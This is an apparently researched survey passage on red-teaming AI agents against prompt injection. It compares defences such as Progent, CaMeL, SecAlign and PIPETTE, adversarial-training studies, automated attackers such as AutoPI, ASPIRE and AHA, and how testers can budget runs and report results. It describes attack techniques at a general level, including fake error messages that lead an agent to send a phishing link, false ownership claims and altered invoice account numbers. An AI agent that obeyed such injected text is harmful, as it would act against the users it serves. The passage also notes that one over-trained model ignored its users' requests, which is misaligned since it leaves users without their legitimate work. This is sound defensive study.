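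Some defences don't need to recognise an attack. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. AutoDojo made real progress against four of the five defences that had nearly stopped the stock attack on GPT-4o-mini, but not against Progent. CaMeL goes further by using the user's request to fix the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside text. Damianakis and Psounis point out that rewriting an injection can't test such a system, because the protection doesn't depend on what the injection says.

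An agent that resists known attacks is more likely to resist new ones if it has this kind of protection. The evidence that it will resist new attacks then comes mostly from the design, and testing with known attacks checks that the developer built it correctly.

These defences depend on knowing what the user wants, and users are often vague. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups by how much the user leaves open. In the first, the user specifies both the action and its details, such as paying a stated amount to a named person. In the second, the user names the action but the agent has to find the details, for example by reading an invoice to pay a bill. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever a message requires. Attacks succeeded much more often on the third group than on the others. A developer who tested an agent only with precise requests would probably overestimate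 its resistance in everyday use.

Damianakis and Psounis also tried Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences of this general type, on Qwen3.6-35B. In each of 351 scenarios, they took one injection that had already worked and replayed it once, unchanged, with the defence on. The injections succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

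The replay was itself a static test. Damianakis and Psounis had adapted the injections to the undefended model, so they treat the three rates as lower limits on what their attacker could achieve. An attacker who knew about the restrictions might stop trying to make the agent call a forbidden tool and instead exploit an action that the user's request permits, for example by changing the account number on an invoice the agent is allowed to pay.

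## Does training on repeated attacks make an agent safer?

Training an agent on successful attacks usually helps it resist similar ones, but is less certain to help against other kinds of attack. Training on thousands of near-copies of the same attack may add little protection. Several studies suggest that training on varied attacks protects better, but the training method can matter just as much.

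### How attacks become training data

Developers often use the attacks that worked on a model to train its next version, a practice called adversarial training. Suppose a fake error message gets the agent in the Slack example to send Alice the phishing link. The developer saves the scenario and adjusts the model's weights until the agent ignores the message and sends only the summary. If an automated attacker has produced 1,000 versions of that error message, the agent gets 1,000 training examples of fake errors but none of other attacks, such as being told that it is in a simulation.

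Two training methods are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent does with a clean page and trains it to do the same when the page contains an attack. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the user's task and receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task without carrying out the planted instruction, and 0 otherwise.

### A larger training set that didn't help

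In *PIPETTE*, released in November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data:

1. Two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 560 scenarios from AgentDyn.
2. The researchers saved every attack that worked at any point in the attackers' own training.
3. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection.
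4. They attacked both copies in 40 AgentDojo scenarios, using three methods that the training had left out. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat messages, while TAP and Genetic are adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per scenario.
5. They scored each copy by whichever method broke the most scenarios.

PISmith was the more successful attacker, but training on its attacks left the agent more vulnerable to unseen attacks than training on RL-Hammer's did. PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 scenarios at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. After reinforcement learning, an unseen attack succeeded against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

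The researchers repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many of the 40 scenarios the most successful unseen attack broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | +8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | −1 |
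| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | +2 |

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks, but acknowledge they haven't shown that this is the only cause.

### How much can eight cases show?

A gap of eight cases is weak evidence that one training set is better, but it could be luck. If the two training sets were equally good and each agent had faced its own random 40 scenarios, a gap of at least eight would appear about one time in ten.

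Both agents faced the same 40 scenarios, so the probability of so large a gap arising by chance depends on how much their failures overlapped. It is below 1% if the PISmith-trained agent failed in the same 11 scenarios as the other agent and in eight more, and about 20% if the two agents failed in entirely different scenarios. He and colleagues report only the total number of failures for each agent. They also report only one result per setup, and training the same agent again might give a different number.

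The other three setups add little evidence. Across them, unseen attacks broke the PISmith-trained agents in 24 of 120 cases and the RL-Hammer-trained agents in 22. The two Llama comparisons are also a poor test of collection size, because PISmith's collection for that model was only 7% larger (1,783 attacks versus 1,671). Only the Qwen3-4B setups compare collections of very different sizes, and training on the larger collection worked better in one and worse in the other.

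The experiment therefore better supports the claim that 67% more attacks brought no visible gain in protection. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that PISmith's attacks made worse training data.

The training method made a larger difference than the choice of attacker. When Qwen3-4B trained on PISmith's attacks, switching from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning reduced the failures from 19 to 5. Some of that gain may have come from the agent doing less. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training, 60.8% after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and 53.6% after fine-tuning. Llama's rate fell from 40.2% to 25.8% after reinforcement learning and to 16.5% after fine-tuning.

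The researchers used only scenarios already known to be vulnerable, as in their comparison of static and adaptive attacks, so 19 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed in general.

### Paying for unfamiliar successes

PIPETTE is also the name of the researchers' remedy. Its attacker earns extra reward for a success that the components of earlier attacks can't explain. The reward builds on the strategy dictionary with which they measured mode collapse:

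1. A technique called dictionary learning reduces the descriptions of successful strategies to 32 recurring components. One is pretending that the user's task is finished, and another is disguising the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.
2. For each new attack, the system finds the combination of components that best reconstructs the description of its strategy. A language model then grades, from 1 to 5, how fully those components explain the attack.
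3. Every 25 rounds of training, the system rebuilds the components to include successes that the old ones explained poorly.

The extra reward for a successful attack is:

novelty reward = 1 − (grade − 1) ÷ 4

A successful attack with a grade of 5 earns no novelty reward, and one with a grade of 2 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns no novelty reward, so the attacker isn't rewarded for writing nonsense. Rebuilding the components stops the attacker from repeating one new trick indefinitely.

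This reward addresses a problem with RL-Hammer, which gets no training signal from a group of attacks that all succeed. Suppose all six attacks in a PIPETTE group succeed, five with familiar methods (grade 5) and one with a less familiar method (grade 2). The rewards for success are equal, so they give no attack an advantage. But PIPETTE compares the novelty rewards separately. Before weighting, the less familiar attack gets an advantage of +2.24 and the others get −0.45 each, so training still moves towards the less familiar method.

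The reward depends on the grader recognising a new strategy. Wen and colleagues' attacker fooled a language-model judge by adding irrelevant questions, and He and colleagues have not checked their grader against human judgments.

### What PIPETTE's attacks added

Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks resisted unseen attacks best in all four setups. On Qwen3-4B, unseen attacks succeeded in eight of the 40 scenarios after reinforcement learning and in one after fine-tuning. On Llama, they succeeded in four after reinforcement learning and two after fine-tuning. That makes 15 of 160 cases, compared with 33 for agents trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's.

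PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and they covered the most tasks. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because PISmith's larger collection helped little. The researchers could separate the effects of size and variety by training agents on equal numbers of attacks from each source.

In the complete system, the agent also checks before acting whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training then scores each word or word fragment the agent writes by whether the model would be more likely to write it when told to ignore the attack or when told to obey it. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole run, which can teach an agent to give up whenever a page looks suspicious.

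The table compares the complete system with the undefended models and with two other defences that train the model, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give tool results less authority than the user's instructions.

| Model and defence | Average success of fixed attacks | Scenarios broken by TAP, of 40 | Scenarios broken by Genetic, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
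|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 13.5% | 3 | 7 | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 1 | 5 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0 | 1 | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 16 | 28 | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 6 | 12 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 47.3% | 20 | 37 | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 2 | 4 | 49.5% |

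PIPETTE and SecOPD performed almost equally against fixed attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, but the Genetic search broke two scenarios with PIPETTE and 12 with SecOPD. On ordinary tasks, results with PIPETTE differed from those of the undefended models by only one task in 97. During adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, however, the agent completed the user's task in 87.5–90% of scenarios, down from 97.5%.

The adaptive attackers were fairly weak, since a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote their attacks. The adaptive results for the complete system also leave out Qwen3-4B, the model with the largest gap between training sets. AgentDojo's tasks were new to the agents, but it shares some tools with AgentDyn and some attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

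### The study of two templates

He and colleagues warned about repetitive training data in their June 2026 paper on a defence called ReTA. They trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer, which clustered around two AgentDojo templates. After this training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The experiment does not clearly show that a narrow set of attacks can leave an agent exposed, though Damianakis and Psounis cite it as evidence of this. The 25.7% is the model's rate before any adversarial training, so the fixed attacks, the generated ones or both could have caused the rise. The rise is also only about 21 more successes in 420 cases, which could be due to chance.

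The average attack success rate across all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6% after training, but the agent may have learned to resist little beyond the attacks it saw repeatedly. Two of the five families were the templates that RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered around. If the training had blocked those two completely and changed nothing else, the average would have been 19.4%.

Another comparison in the ReTA paper gives stronger evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. The Genetic search succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against the undefended model, and in 20 after the model was trained by reinforcement learning on fixed templates alone. It succeeded in 7 after the model was trained on successful attacks from an attacker rewarded for unfamiliar strategies. Those attacks were adapted to the model as well as more varied, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

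A more direct test of the novelty reward was less convincing. He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without the reward and trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each stage. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% at the first stage to 20% at the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The rates moved in opposite directions, but they ended only five percentage points apart.

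PIPETTE and ReTA come from the same four researchers and use similar methods, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Keeping the number of attacks fixed

The cleanest way to test whether variety helps is to change the number of techniques while keeping the number of attacks the same. For example, a developer could train one agent on 1,000 attacks that use five techniques and another on 1,000 attacks that use 50. If the second agent resists new attacks better, the reason can't be that it saw more examples.

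*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which AutoPI and PIPETTE both cite, breaks jailbreaks down into reusable "skills". PIPETTE borrows this approach for its components. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the study found that covering more skills improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks even when the training set stayed the same size.

This supports the general idea but doesn't show how large the benefit would be for injections, which an agent can't simply refuse. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained an agent on AutoPI's attacks and leave a comparison with equal training budgets to future work.

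### Broad resistance from two simple attacks

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the attacks used in training don't have to be varied. Its training examples contained only two types of attack. In 90% of them, an extra instruction followed the data. In the other 10%, a fake reply came before the extra instruction, making the original task look finished.

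The researchers then tested the models with much stronger attacks, which used automated optimisation to find effective strings of text. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each model. StruQ is an earlier defence that the researchers trained on the same data.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

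The main difference between the two defences is the training objective. StruQ trains the model to give the right answer, while SecAlign also shows it the answer the attacker wants and trains it to prefer the right one. It does this by increasing a margin:

margin = log(p_right ÷ p0_right) − log(p_wrong ÷ p0_wrong)

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, and p0 is that probability before training. If training doubles the probability of the right answer but leaves that of the wrong one unchanged, the margin is about 0.7. If it also makes the wrong answer 100 times less likely, the margin rises to about 5.3. Chen and colleagues argue that StruQ leaves the model vulnerable because making one good answer more likely does little to suppress a particular bad one.

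The tests were much simpler than attacks on an agent. The models wrote a single reply without using tools, and the attacker always tried to make that reply begin with a particular word. Still, *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper by other researchers on breaking defences of this kind, similarly describes SecAlign as resisting almost all injections produced by GCG, one of the optimisation methods.

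### How the successor failed

SecAlign was less resistant to attack in later tests. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained larger models with an improved version of the method and the same two types of attack. On a benchmark of simple instructions, fixed attacks against Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 0.5% of the time, but GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. When the same model was trained with the original SecAlign method, GCG succeeded 53.8% of the time.

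GCG needs access to a model's weights, which is realistic for Meta-SecAlign because Meta released them. Attackers without the weights may find the model harder to break, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't resist strong adaptive attacks, including those of Nasr and colleagues.

Training on two simple attacks was not enough to prevent these failures, but a more varied training set might not have prevented them either. Testing that would require training the same model with SecAlign's objective on a more varied set of the same size.

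### When repetition teaches the wrong rule

An agent can also learn from features of the training attacks that are unrelated to their danger. SecAlign's training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way had learned to ignore the last instruction it received, which in an agent is often the user's request.

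The model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and sometimes returned an empty reply. Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data raised the completion rate to 84.5%. The attack success rate was 0% for the original model, which ignored its users, and 1.9% for the repaired one, so a developer who looked only at resistance to attacks would have chosen the original.

The route an attack takes can cause a similar problem. Damianakis and Psounis relay an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5: training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted into the conversation. Counting techniques would not reveal this weakness, because the same wording can arrive by either route.

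## How can testers reuse past attacks and still find new ones?

Testers can reuse old attacks without limiting themselves to old weaknesses if they store more than the exact text of each attack and set aside part of their budget for unfamiliar ones. Besides payloads and techniques, they can record why an attack worked and what they learned about searching, such as when to give up on an entry point.

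| What testers keep | What they can still vary | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Only the agent and the number of runs | Any attack with different wording |
| Technique | The wording and the attacker's goal | Techniques missing from the list, and untried channels |
| Search lesson | Almost everything about the attack | Approaches that failed in earlier searches but would work now |
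| Testable explanation | The wording, the steps and often the setting | Weaknesses whose cause nobody has guessed |

A payload takes the least effort to reuse and is the best of the four for comparing two versions of an agent. The other three require a person or a model to write a new attack each time, so a changed result may come from the new text rather than from the agent.

### Sweeping a list of techniques

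AutoPI, the attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built, uses the PIAtlas taxonomy as a checklist. In each scenario, its full search has three stages:

1. It tries the benchmark's stock template.
2. A language model writes one short attack for each of 132 sub-techniques. The model knows the user's task and the attacker's goal, and it sees the document in which its text will appear.
3. AutoPI reworks each failed attack up to three times. A model acting as judge reads the record of the run and reports what went wrong, for example that the agent treated the text as data. The new version has to use the same sub-technique.

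This adds up to 1 + 132 + (132 × 3) = 529 attempts at most, and AutoPI stops at the first success.

The table compares several searches against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. The attempt limits for the full search, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill are set so that all three use the same total compute, including any training. The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs of 100 attempts, which can only raise those counts.

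| Search | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep without reworking | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, full search | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, stock template reworked | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| Full search and reworked template combined | 1,130 | 70.6% | 32 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

AutoPI's full search succeeded with 91% of the techniques, compared with 65% for PIMiner, the best competing method. But Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios in far fewer attempts.

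The combined row shows that adding a sweep to an already strong template broke only about 23 more of the 949 scenarios, but raised the number of working techniques from 20 to 32. Those 12 extra techniques matter to a developer who plans to block whatever worked, but not to someone who only has to show that the agent can be hijacked.

Damianakis and Psounis suggest that a tester could rework a strong template until it stops giving useful results, then start a sweep. Reworking stopped producing new techniques after about 100 attempts per scenario, so a tester interested in variety could have switched to a sweep at that point.

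A technique with no recorded success may still work. In the full search, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appear in no successful attack, but AutoPI tries most kinds of obfuscation late and often stops before reaching them. Splitting the instruction into pieces, rewording it and appealing to emotion each worked for at least one rival. For an especially important scenario, a tester can let the sweep continue after the first success.

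AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt to write attacks, compared with 14.4 for PIMiner, but its full search on AgentDojo required 305,400 runs of the agent. If the agent is slow or expensive to run, the number of runs matters more than the GPU time spent writing each attack.

Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate on the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5 is 20% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, but the difference is only one or two scenarios.

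### Is the coverage score circular?

AutoPI's attacks come from PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis also use to measure how varied those attacks are. AutoPI could therefore score well just by filling in the categories that the score counts. The researchers ran several checks for this.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack three times from its text alone, and a technique counted only if at least two of the three labels included it. Of the 132 successes from the sweep, 78% contained the technique that AutoPI had specified, so the score isn't simply a count of AutoPI's instructions.

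AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks to 2.5 techniques when the attackers are compared at 98 successes each. Many of AutoPI's successes in that comparison came from the stock template, which it always tries first. When the scenarios where the template worked are excluded, AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques in 132 successes and PIMiner averaged 20.8.

The remaining check, which doesn't use the taxonomy, hides each attack's goal, turns the rest of the text into a list of numbers and measures the average distance between attacks. The result depended on which model produced the numbers. With one model, AutoPI led PIMiner by 0.47 to 0.45. With the other, PIMiner led with 0.53, and AutoPI scored between 0.48 and 0.50. AutoPI led with both models once the template's scenarios were left out.

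The model that favoured AutoPI is also not fully independent of the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis had already used it in *SoK* to recover PIAtlas's categories from attack texts, instructing it to focus on rhetorical strategy.

On IPI Arena, by contrast, PIMiner averaged 16.9 distinct techniques and AutoPI 8.8, with eight successes each. PIMiner's attacks there contained about five techniques each, while AutoPI's contained fewer than two, so a small sample favours the attacker that uses more techniques per attack.

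The checks support a real but modest lead for AutoPI on AgentDojo, smaller than the headline figures of 31 and 22 techniques suggest. Part of the gap may also come from the labelling. Claude's safety filter blocked some of the calls, so 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner had broken were left out of the count.

None of the checks can show whether an attacker found a technique that PIAtlas leaves out, because an unlisted technique gets no credit. A better test would be to score the same attacks with a second taxonomy, or to have people sort them without seeing any list. Damianakis and Psounis leave tests with other taxonomies to future work.

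### A taxonomy is also a library

PIAtlas catalogs known attacks at a more general level than individual payloads. Its sub-techniques are forms that Damianakis and Psounis found in public sources. They add a new class only if it meets four conditions, including that it recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. This keeps the list from filling up with oddities, but it also leaves out newly discovered classes of attack.

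Damianakis and Psounis describe the claim that six classes cover the attack space as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Testers can help check it by recording successful attacks that don't fit any class, instead of forcing them into the nearest one.

The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out how an attack is delivered and what the attacker's goal is. If a tester puts a familiar instruction in the title of a Slack channel and the agent obeys it, the tester has found a new weakness, but technique coverage stays the same.

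Even known techniques can be combined in more ways than anyone can test. AutoPI prompts for one sub-technique at a time, but the median benchmark template uses three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. Testing every pair once in a single scenario would take more than twice as many runs as testing every sub-technique once in each of 30 scenarios.

### Mixing old leads with new ones

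Experiments with *ASPIRE* suggest that reuse and exploration can help each other. *ASPIRE* has an exploring planner, which looks for new kinds of harm and untested routes, and an exploiting planner, which revises attacks that nearly worked and checks whether a known weakness also appears elsewhere. The table shows the results with one planner removed.

| Planners | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
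|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Using both planners gave the best result on both measures. This is probably because the exploring planner finds attacks that almost work and the exploiting planner gets them to work. Without the exploring planner, the exploiting planner had only the leads from an initial reading of the agent's tools, so it soon ran out of leads.

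The table doesn't show how large each planner's share should be. Each planner can propose up to eight tests per round. If that limit stayed the same when a planner worked alone, the combined version ran up to twice as many tests, which would explain part of its lead in vulnerabilities. The 52.4% figure covers only AgentDojo, while the 96 vulnerabilities appear to come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn together.

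Under its instructions, the exploring planner reserves one test in each round for a kind of harm that isn't yet on its list, even if it still has older ideas to try. The new harm must be a real change in the world, such as a deleted event, and can't be a listed harm under a new name.

*ASPIRE* also stores lessons from turning points in earlier searches, such as a search that recovered after moving the attack text to another channel. Each lesson records the type of decision, when the lesson applies, what happened, what to do next, and whether it is encouragement or a warning. For example, a lesson might be to change the entry point after repeated refusals instead of rewriting the text again. The planner can ignore a lesson that conflicts with the current agent's observed behavior.

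This memory raised the attack success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points on AgentDojo and 7.1 on AgentDyn, with gains of 5.5 to 8.5 points across four attacker models. The comparison covers only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the lessons led to more varied attacks. A warning to avoid a channel could prevent many wasted runs on one agent but cause testers to miss a weakness in another.

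*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) describes a simpler system that decides when to switch by scoring each response from 0 to 100 on how badly the agent failed. Below 50, the system moves to a different part of its prompt collection. Between 50 and 80, it tries similar prompts, and from 80 up it alters the prompt more aggressively. At 100, it treats the area as finished and moves on, which stops it from repeating a perfect attack.

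In a small test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average score was 80 with all these moves, 55 with alterations alone and 43 without alterations. Each version ran for only ten rounds, and the scores measure severity, not variety. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that their search is limited by its starting prompts and alterations.

### Letting a machine add to the library

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an automated system could expand a library of jailbreaks. The system searches recent papers, scores their methods for novelty and reported results, and writes code for the promising ones. It can also combine ideas from several papers. It tries each attack on a small set of harmful requests before adding it to the library, and reworks any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time.

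The library started with four attacks made by people, and the system added eight. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the library on Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model from 2024:

| Attacks in the library | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Made by people only | 75% |
| Proposed by the system only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper reports 86% for the combined library in its text but 82% in both the comparison table and the main results, so 82% is probably correct.

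The differences are small. If this test used 240 requests, as the main test did, four percentage points is about ten requests. The combined library was also the largest, so its lead may come from having more attacks to choose from rather than from mixing two sources.

Some of the eight attacks the system proposed were already published, such as rewriting a request in the past tense, while others were its own, such as one based on logic puzzles. Reading papers helps keep a library up to date, but it mostly adds attacks that somebody else has already found. The 30% threshold may narrow the library further, because a method that exposes a rare but serious weakness could fail the trial.

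Zhou and colleagues tested only chat models and suggested testing agents in future work. A similar system for agents would also need to search for new channels and kinds of harm.

### Storing the reason an attack worked

A stored payload that stops working tells a tester very little. The developer may have fixed the weakness, or the text may not suit the new version of the agent. AHA, the attacker from Mao and colleagues, helps to separate these possibilities because it stores explanations that evidence can refute. In one of their examples, the attacker claims to own a resource and the agent accepts the claim:

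- Explanation: the agent treats a claim of ownership as proof of permission.
- Condition: nothing else checks permission before the sensitive action.
- Evidence against it: the agent verifies who owns the resource.

If the attack fails after an update, the tester can look for a new ownership check, which would account for the failure. If there isn't one, the explanation of why the attack worked may be wrong, or the attack may be badly written.

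AHA must write down its explanation and the evidence that would refute it before it writes the attack. This stops it from inventing a reason after a lucky success. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack, and only if:

(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests give 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, which is enough, but three in five give 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, which is too low.

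Besides AgentDyn and DTap, Mao and colleagues used AgentHazard, a benchmark in which a malicious user spreads a harmful task over several messages. AHA's average success rate across all three was 47.0%, with one attempt at each unfamiliar scenario. The best competing method, which stored an attack program instead of explanations, reached 32.8%.

Replaying the benchmarks' own published payloads unchanged worked better than any of these rival methods. Averaging the paper's results for replay gives 37.0%, ten percentage points below AHA. Replay is a demanding comparison because the benchmarks' creators wrote each payload for its scenario.

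AHA also used stronger models than its rivals. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did its research and wrote its attacks, while the rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max to develop theirs. In a smaller test on one target model, AHA used Qwen-3.7-Max too. It tied with the best rival on AgentHazard at 70.0%, and led by 33.9% to 23.2% on AgentDyn and by only 53.1% to 52.0% on DTap.

Requiring evidence that could refute an explanation seems to help on unfamiliar scenarios, where removing that requirement lowered AHA's average success rate by 13.4 percentage points. AHA also has a reviewer model that checks its explanations every ten rounds. In one setting, removing the reviewer barely changed the success rate during the search (74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered it on unfamiliar scenarios by 17.8 points. A tester who judges stored attacks by how well they did during the search may therefore keep ones that work poorly on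 new scenarios.

Explanations don't always carry over either. When Mao and colleagues attacked one model using explanations from another, the attacks succeeded 88% as often, on average, as those using the target's own explanations. But attacks using explanations from DTap succeeded in only 7.7% of AgentDyn scenarios, perhaps because many of the explanations depended on features of DTap's business systems.

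The 117 explanations fall into eight families, most of them familiar, such as false claims of authorisation, harm split across several steps and fictional framing. AHA is therefore better evidence that explanations make known weaknesses easier to reuse than that they lead to new classes of attack.

When AHA looks for a new mechanism, it gives the model that proposes one only the number of existing explanations and the categories they cover. Leaving out the old attacks could help the model propose something new, because it has no examples to copy. Human testers could similarly write down their own ideas before opening the library.

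### Dividing 1,000 runs

Suppose a developer can run an agent 1,000 times after each change and has a library of 72 stored attacks, each with its full scenario. The developer first makes a minor change to the wording of the system prompt. Later, the developer gives the agent a calendar tool that can read invitations from strangers and send invitations to anyone. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the runs in each case.

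| Type of test | Minor update | New calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored attacks | 600 | 216 |
| Technique sweep | 272 | 272 |
| Open exploration | 128 | 512 |

The minor update leaves the agent's tools and channels unchanged, so the main worry is that an old attack has started working again. The developer runs each stored attack five times, which uses 360 runs. The other 240 are enough for 60 more runs on each of four attacks whose results seem to have changed. If no results have changed, the developer can use those 240 runs for exploration instead.

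The technique sweep uses one new attack for each of PIAtlas's 34 techniques in each of eight scenarios, 272 in total, to check whether the agent resists only the stored wording. If a technique works 30% of the time, eight independent attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. If it works 10% of the time, the chance is only 57%, so the sweep can miss weaker techniques. AutoPI's full search would be more thorough, but it can take up to 529 attempts per scenario, so 1,000 runs might not cover even two.

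The last 128 runs are enough for one full search with *ASPIRE*. The routes an attack can take haven't changed in any obvious way, but earlier searches may have missed some of them.

The calendar tool creates new routes for attack, and the old library has no attacks designed for them. The developer so uses about half the runs for exploration, which is enough for four searches of 128 runs each. Two searches could cover text in invitations, one could cover emails and web pages that make the agent misuse the calendar, and one could cover calendar entries that influence a later session.

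The sweep stays the same size, but all eight scenarios now place the attack in a calendar entry. This tests familiar techniques in a channel where nobody has tried them.

Replaying old attacks is still useful because the new tool might give them another way to do harm. For example, an instruction to send Alice a phishing link may fail when the agent asks for confirmation before sending email but succeed if the agent can put the link in an invitation. The check for success therefore has to cover invitations as well as email. Running each stored attack three times takes 216 runs and gives an 88% chance of catching an attack that now works half the time, but it will usually miss one that works 5% of the time.

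These divisions are judgments that none of the studies here tested. The results from *ASPIRE* support mixing old attack ideas with new ones but don't show which proportions work best. A team that has a much larger library, or is testing an agent that can move money, might reasonably choose differently.

The developer should set a minimum number of runs for exploring untested routes before testing starts. Replaying and reworking known attacks produces successes sooner, so a team that keeps moving runs to whatever is working may have none left for exploration.

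### What a test report should state

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that evaluations report technique coverage and results for each class of attack along with the success rate. A report on an agent should also list the channels and consequences, since a technique count includes neither. The table shows, with invented results, how the developer might report the calendar test.

| What to report | Example |
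|---|---|
| Techniques | 34 tried, 6 succeeded |
| Channels | 5 of 7 places where outsiders can leave text tried, 2 led to a success |
| Consequences | 9 of 14 harmful actions tried, 3 occurred |
| Channel and consequence pairs | 31 of 98 tried, 4 succeeded |
| Attempts allowed | 3 per stored attack, 8 per technique, 512 in open exploration |
| Source of the attacks, by runs | 22% stored payloads, 27% new wording of listed techniques, 51% open exploration |
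| Source of the successes | 11 distinct successful attacks, 9 of which used a listed technique |

A red-teaming report needs separate counts of the techniques tried and the techniques that succeeded. AutoPI's coverage score counts only successes, so a low score can mean either a robust agent or a narrow test. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded with only nine techniques, though its full search could try all 34. That is a good result for the developer, but the same score from a test that tried only nine techniques would provide no evidence about the other 25.

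The row for pairs shows that the developer tested fewer than a third of the 98 possible combinations of channel and consequence. The separate counts, five channels and nine consequences, make the testing look more thorough than it was. *ASPIRE* keeps a similar map that separates confirmed, partial, failed and untested combinations, and it doesn't treat a failed attempt as proof that a route is safe.

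The share of reused attacks is harder to measure, because open exploration can rediscover old methods. *ASPIRE*, for example, succeeded with only six methods. The developer should therefore label the successful attacks afterwards instead of counting everything from open exploration as new. In the example, half the runs were open exploration, but only two of the 11 successful attacks used a technique that wasn't on the list. An attack with a familiar technique can still reveal a new weakness if it arrives through a new channel or causes a new kind of harm, so the developer should report which part was new.
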